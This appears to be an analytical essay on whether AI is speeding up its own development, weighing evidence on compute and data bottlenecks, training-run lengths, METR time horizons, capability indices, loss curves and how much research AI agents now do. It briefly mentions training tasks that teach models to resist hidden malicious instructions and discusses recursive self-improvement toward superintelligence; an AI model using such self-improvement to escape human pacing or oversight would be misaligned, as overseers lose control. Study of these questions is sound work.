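Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they used the raw amount of research compute, which implies that labour replaces compute easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers don't speed up progress unless the number of large experiments also rises.

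The two results come from the same history. Chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute per researcher, which looks as if they were substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would have to if nothing could replace them.

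Which result to believe therefore depends on whether researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. If small experiments are enough, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in the simpler models. If experiments have to match the largest models, better software doesn't increase their number, which depends only on how the company divides its chips between research and training. With σ below 1, an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find over time. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

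The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the number could not respond to prices, and they accept that their estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

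The result for raw compute is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated chip prices, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold and, with equal weights, would imply a ceiling of roughly 300.

### Whether AI researchers could need less compute

Davidson accepts that compute could be a bottleneck but expects the limit to be high, partly because researchers can often learn from small experiments. He points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments near the largest scale must have fallen over the past decade, yet software progress didn't slow. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a leading company could have raised its experimental budget in step with its training runs even while the worldwide number of such experiments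 fell. Small tests can also mislead, because some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale.

Better researchers would also choose better experiments and stop the failing ones early. Studies of factories measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. If that is right, a ceiling of 5.7 is too low, because more talented humans alone would exceed it. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the researchers surveyed may never have worked at a company short of compute.

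Some improvements need few large experiments. AI researchers could write better tools around a finished model, make existing code run faster or produce better training data. Davidson argues that progress can continue as long as one such route stays open. He also notes that industries adapt to a shortage over time by changing how they work, which is why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, though this is speculative because they would also have to test the new ways of working.

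The economic studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. That is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, but it isn't evidence that the true ceiling is high.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore not hold back an explosion until its late stages. He says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already brings a 32-fold speed-up at ρ = 0 and a smaller, though still dramatic, tenfold speed-up at −0.2.

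He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a software explosion happens despite the limit, and calls the figures very tentative. He defines a software explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. That is five years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year from software and chips together, so an acceleration could fall short of his definition and still be large.

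A company could test whether compute is starting to limit its research by adding AI researchers while holding its chips constant and seeing whether progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier test of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published results from either test.

The evidence on compute is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, when a growing queue for compute would be expected to lower that number, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot.

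OpenAI has other uses for chips that become free. In August it restricted its new model Astra to more secure systems, and within a week the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. OpenAI also needs chips for AI labour, and the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July. This evidence is consistent with a shortage of compute, but researchers were asking for more chips long before AI agents arrived, and nobody has shown that the shortage is getting worse.

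### Whether data would run out

More chips wouldn't help if AI had nothing useful to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies now rely more on reinforcement learning. In mathematics, for example, a model can write many problems and solutions, keep those that pass a check, and train on them.

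Much of AI research has no automatic check. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, but it can't easily score the choice of a research direction, the coordination of dozens of projects or the decision to abandon one. Cunningham and colleagues note that new model designs are also expensive to check.

Tom Reed's essay granted that AI would automate AI research but argued that other abilities would lag behind. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says a shortage of data would also slow the automation of research itself, because much of what researchers and engineers know exists only in their heads. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he thinks companies would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would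 take even longer. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

Feedback of this kind is expensive. AI companies' annual spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars in two years, and some people guess that generating data takes about a fifth of their compute. Even with enough money, companies can run short of experts to design the tasks. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies, including tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Those tasks need experts in such attacks to design them, and McIntyre says the number available to hire is limited.

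Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human work to catch up. He thinks most other jobs are in that position now. AI also gains experience slowly in the physical world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

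Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than current AI does. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, and automated researchers might find it quickly. They could confirm that it works by testing it on a small sample of real tasks. Forethought also published a search for data bottlenecks, whose author "ended up sceptical" that any of them would stop an explosion from accelerating.

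Reed's argument is more convincing for chip factories and management than for AI software. AI companies have unmatched records of their own research, as Chan and colleagues note, and can produce more by running more experiments. A company learns whether a researcher chose well by trying the idea, which takes compute, so the shortage of data on research judgement is partly a shortage of compute. Some evidence also suggests that models' judgement can improve without years of special recordings. In Anthropic's own comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, its model Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

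If data were starting to limit progress, AI would keep improving at work that a program can score and stall at other work, even as companies spent more on experts. OpenAI's figures for its research agents fit part of that pattern but don't show a stall. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, though people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write, but a plan takes few words, so its share of the text is a poor measure of its importance.

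### How long it takes to train a model

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips and data, because researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the usual equations put no limit on how much research can happen at once. The equations therefore imply that enough researchers could finish any amount of research almost immediately.

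The longest wait is for the training run, which can take three months or more. At that pace, a company can train at most four generations a year, one after another. To reach Davidson's 100,000-fold improvement in a year, each generation would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last. That is far more than companies achieve now, though not impossible.

Companies could also shorten their training runs. If a better method halves the compute a model needs, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, or train for just as long and get a better one. Faster progress favours the shorter run. *The longest training run*, a report by Epoch AI, observes that new methods can make a long run obsolete before it ends.

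A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date and can use only the methods available when it starts. Starting later leaves less time but allows better methods. The best run length is about 11 months if software efficiency triples every year, and about one month if software improves ten times as fast. Epoch AI's estimates also account for better chips and growing budgets, which shorten the best length further.

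Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. In its spreadsheet model, an explosion that begins with 100-day training runs takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other settings are extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. The note is rough, but a delay of this size would matter to anyone who expects superintelligence within weeks of full automation, and much less to anyone planning for the next decade.

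A company can avoid some of the wait for a new base model by repeatedly improving the one it has with reinforcement learning and better tools. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. If training runs were becoming the bottleneck, they would take up a growing share of the time between base models as coding and small experiments got faster. Outsiders can't measure that share from release dates, because a new release may be an old base model with more reinforcement learning.

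## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If AI is already speeding up its own development, measures of AI ability should be rising faster than before. Several are, though the pace picked up at different times: in 2024 for time horizons and benchmark scores, in late 2025 for Anthropic's models, and in early 2026 for OpenAI's pretraining loss. A one-time change, such as a new training method or a jump in spending, can also steepen a trend, but progress then settles at the new pace or slows again once companies have used up the easy gains. Strong feedback from AI-led research would keep making the trend steeper as the models improved.

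### Time horizons

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long skilled people took. METR finds it by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a set of mostly software tasks to the logarithm of that time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein.

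METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It noted that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the horizons of recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimated speed-up therefore depends on which models analysts include and when they date the change in trend.

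The times METR records for people are also uncertain, because few people attempted some tasks and nobody finished others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

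The same proportional gain in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress would seem to speed up as models' horizons passed through this range, then slow down. This could exaggerate growth in the years when the best models were in that range, but Claude Opus 4.5 is far beyond it.

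The newest models raise a different problem, because a set of tasks can locate a model's horizon only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rising horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about open-ended work that requires judgement, and such work matters a great deal for automating research.

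### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare models that took different tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

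Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up by 90 per cent in April 2024. But a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes this objection to the bend in time horizons.

One answer is to test how well each curve predicts data it hasn't been fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date (a mathematical singularity). The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. They used four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's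 time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test doesn't show whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating.

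WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a change in the trend reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

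The 2024 break also looks different when each company has its own trend. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into late 2026, points out that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one speed-up of about twofold, and the best score in the industry followed whichever company was ahead. Scores from Epoch AI's table fit this account, at least up to 2025:

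| Company | Models compared | Dates | Score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 126 to 128 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to August 2025 | 128 to 150 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 119 to 130 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 to November 2025 | 130 to 150 | 14 |

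The exact rates depend heavily on the choice of models. OpenAI's first row starts just after GPT-4's large improvement, so the later acceleration looks bigger than twofold. The scores of early models are also uncertain, with a range of 115 to 133 for GPT-4.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use. If so, loss should track underlying progress better than benchmarks, which models soon master.

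The record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for newer models. Loss is usually calculated with natural logarithms, as Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains, so these figures mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and more than 45 per cent for newer models.

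In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the new rate four to ten times the old one.

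The sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But it had fallen by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a year apart according to Epoch AI's table. Progress in 2026 is only about twice as fast as it was in that year. That is still impressive, because each tenfold increase in training compute usually reduces loss by less than the one before.

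The long flat stretch also suggests a cause largely unrelated to AI-led research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and used all its delayed improvements at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The company could then have caught up quickly by training larger models on compute it already had. gw is not certain of this but thinks it should be the default explanation. It fits the timing well, and if it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

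Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per fragment without being worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch hides some real progress and makes the later break look larger than it was. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why loss began falling faster in 2026.

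Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by no more than it used to, bigger training runs would explain the break. If it lowered loss by more, OpenAI must have found better methods or data, though people could have found them without much help from AI.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve. The two companies use different data, so the levels of their curves can't be compared. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation, since Anthropic had less catching up to do.

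In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The following figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) show how much this omission matters. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

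| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

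Loss still matters when other training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and a fall of less than 0.03 in loss between them went with a gain of ten points. METR also finds that neither the Epoch index nor its own capability index shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. That is puzzling given the GPT-4.5 comparison, although one pair of models proves little.

On 5 December, Kinniment and two METR colleagues offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so improvements in this skill can raise scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in 2024 and 2025, then more from better base models in 2026. The source of progress could therefore have shifted without much change in the overall pace.

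### Whether the scales create the acceleration

None of these measures has natural units of ability, so their trends have the same problem of scale that Chalmers faced. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. This increase would be larger than all earlier progress if ability were proportional to hours, but it is little more than one doubling on a logarithmic scale.

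The Capabilities Index avoids such jumps only by assuming a particular relationship between scores and ability. On a benchmark where a is 1, its formula treats a rise from 27 to 73 per cent as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73 to 95. Other S-shaped curves might fit the results equally well but space the models differently. Benchmark designers also choose questions that current models find hard but not impossible. If new benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty than old ones, the slope of the index can change even when ability is rising steadily. Time horizons and the index depend on similar kinds of tests, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

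Loss has exact units, but it measures how well a model predicts text rather than what the model can do. If a model's loss on code falls from 0.8 to 0.7, it might have learned trivial habits of programmers or learned to reason about what a program does.

OpenAI's scores began to rise much faster from about 128. Rescaling can turn any rising curve into a straight line, but the same scale has to work for every company. If points above 128 were simply easier to gain, Anthropic's models should also have sped up on reaching that level, but they went from 130 to 150 at nearly the same pace as from 119 to 130. OpenAI therefore did speed up relative to Anthropic in 2024, whatever the right scale is. The comparison is much weaker evidence of how large the speed-up was, and a claim such as "twice as fast" is exact only on the scale used to calculate it.

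### One step or a feedback loop

AI-led research does not explain the acceleration of 2024 well, because AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. Reasoning models, together with the one-off growth in compute for reinforcement learning, explain it much better. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concludes that, if this boost ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 is more ambiguous, but delayed pretraining could account for most of it.

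The strongest candidate for AI speeding up its own development is the roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to AI, largely based on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

nostalgebraist suggests that this could instead be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. The size of the change fits, but the timing is awkward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already reasoned at length in February 2025, and its score had risen by seven points over the previous version with almost no change in loss. The explanation still works if Anthropic increased reinforcement learning much further later that year, which outsiders can't check.

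Alternatively, one unusually good model may account for much of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, a larger series of Anthropic models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not, so progress also seems to have been faster after the jump.

More training compute is a less likely explanation. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. That points to better methods, although the figure leaves out compute spent on the experiments used to develop those methods.

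The acceleration would still matter for an intelligence explosion even if AI labour contributed less to it than METR thinks. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress can speed up because AI adds research labour or because the same research yields more, as happened with reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts the first explanation should therefore raise their estimate of the returns to research. That is right for the period of the acceleration, but when a productive new method raises returns, they may fall again after a few years.

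Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single change of slope can't show that it will, because a lasting twofold speed-up and the start of an intelligence explosion look the same at first. If the change comes from AI models that are better at research, Anthropic's trend should steepen again as its models improve, even without faster growth in compute. If it comes from more reinforcement learning, the trend should stay at its new slope or flatten once that part of training can no longer grow faster than the rest.

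## How much of AI research AI now does

AI research involves engineering, running experiments and choosing what to study. At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and often beats people at experiments judged by a fixed score. It is much weaker at choosing research directions and recognising when one has failed. Most of the detailed evidence is about one company, Anthropic, and relies largely on its own data.

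### Writing the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That probably understates Claude's share, since the rest includes files that ordinary programs generate. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The paper says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than what engineers achieve with them.

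Claude's code also works more often than it used to. On the hardest and least clearly specified tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to one obscure setting, a job that would normally have taken two or three days.

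Outside researchers have confirmed that AI is good at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research projects to carry out alone. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and got stuck on only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to end up in a loop of errors.

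People still have to check AI's work, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

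Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is and don't apply to real training runs. The models can still be compared fairly with each other because they all start from the same code.

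Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

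The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, this is a much better result than speeding up code, because it required hypotheses as well as trial and error.

OpenAI has described a similar success. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after receiving fairly vague instructions. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. However, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) omits the episode. The card also rates every GPT-5.6 model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

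### Choosing what to study

To test models' research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent five months later.

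This selection favours the models, because the researcher's choice had room for improvement every time. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of those. Taken at face value, the two results imply that Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if the researchers' choices had room for improvement more than two-thirds of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

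Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents' judgement over a whole research project. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results like conference submissions. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for running experiments.

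The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it.

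Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But the failures were severe, and nearly all recurred when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents also lack new ideas on tasks where they can measure their progress, so unclear scoring can't be the whole explanation. The company Prime Intellect gave agents such a task without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and their best results combined ideas close to ones already in the literature.

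Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure, estimating that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AI that does a quarter of the research work does not necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

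Favaro and Clark argue that judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and between them researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI could do most of that work while people only set the direction. Kirgis and colleagues agree that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research. But agents also struggle with some of the incremental work. When METR asked them to speed up the training of a small model, they made only modest gains.

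### Whether AI makes people faster

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown how badly people can misjudge this.

In a 2025 trial, METR gave experienced open-source programmers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They took about 20 per cent longer with AI on average, but thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Some of them were new to the tools, which explains part of the slowdown. That explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff, who use AI all day, but they could still overestimate how much it helps.

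A follow-up trial suggested that newer models do make programmers faster, but could not establish by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and its raw result was probably too low. Many developers were also running several agents at once, so the time they spent on one task was no longer a good measure of their output.

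In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the 2025 trial in mind. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are upper limits on the productivity gain, because people choose AI for the jobs it does well and use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

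### From more code to faster research

Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in merged code instead of asking people how productive they feel. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI has not helped with the rest of their work. In the simplest economic model,

researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

This gives 8^0.5, so each researcher now gets about 2.8 times as much research done.

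Kwa found that the researcher speed-up is close to 2.8 regardless of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about results. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made coding more than 20 times as fast and freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, and AI has made it only about five times as fast.

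That is a coincidence of the number eight. The table also applies Kwa's equations to a hypothetical 64-fold rise. The elasticity σ is low when code substitutes poorly for other work and high when it substitutes well.

| σ | Researcher speed-up from 8 times the code | From 64 times the code (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 17 |

If the amount of merged code keeps rising, it will become weaker evidence about research, even when the code is good.

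Kwa notes that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, as it seems to have done in METR's 2025 trial, where a rough central estimate was 1.83 times as many. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researcher speed-up falls to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or spend longer on coding because it has become fun, but AI probably helps with some work besides coding. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

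Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress grows as the researcher speed-up to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same. Making researchers 2.5 times as fast makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires making them 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling it requires a researcher speed-up of about 5.

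Under these rules, if Anthropic's researchers were four times as productive in March, as staff estimated in the poll, the company's progress should have been 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic judged that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling and mostly in engineering. The fourfold estimate was probably too high, unless compute limits research more than either rule assumes.

### Agents take the easy gains first

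All these estimates are about people working with AI. To find out what agents can add on their own, METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. METR classified the contributions in April 2026 and found that the average percentage gain from each had stayed about the same.

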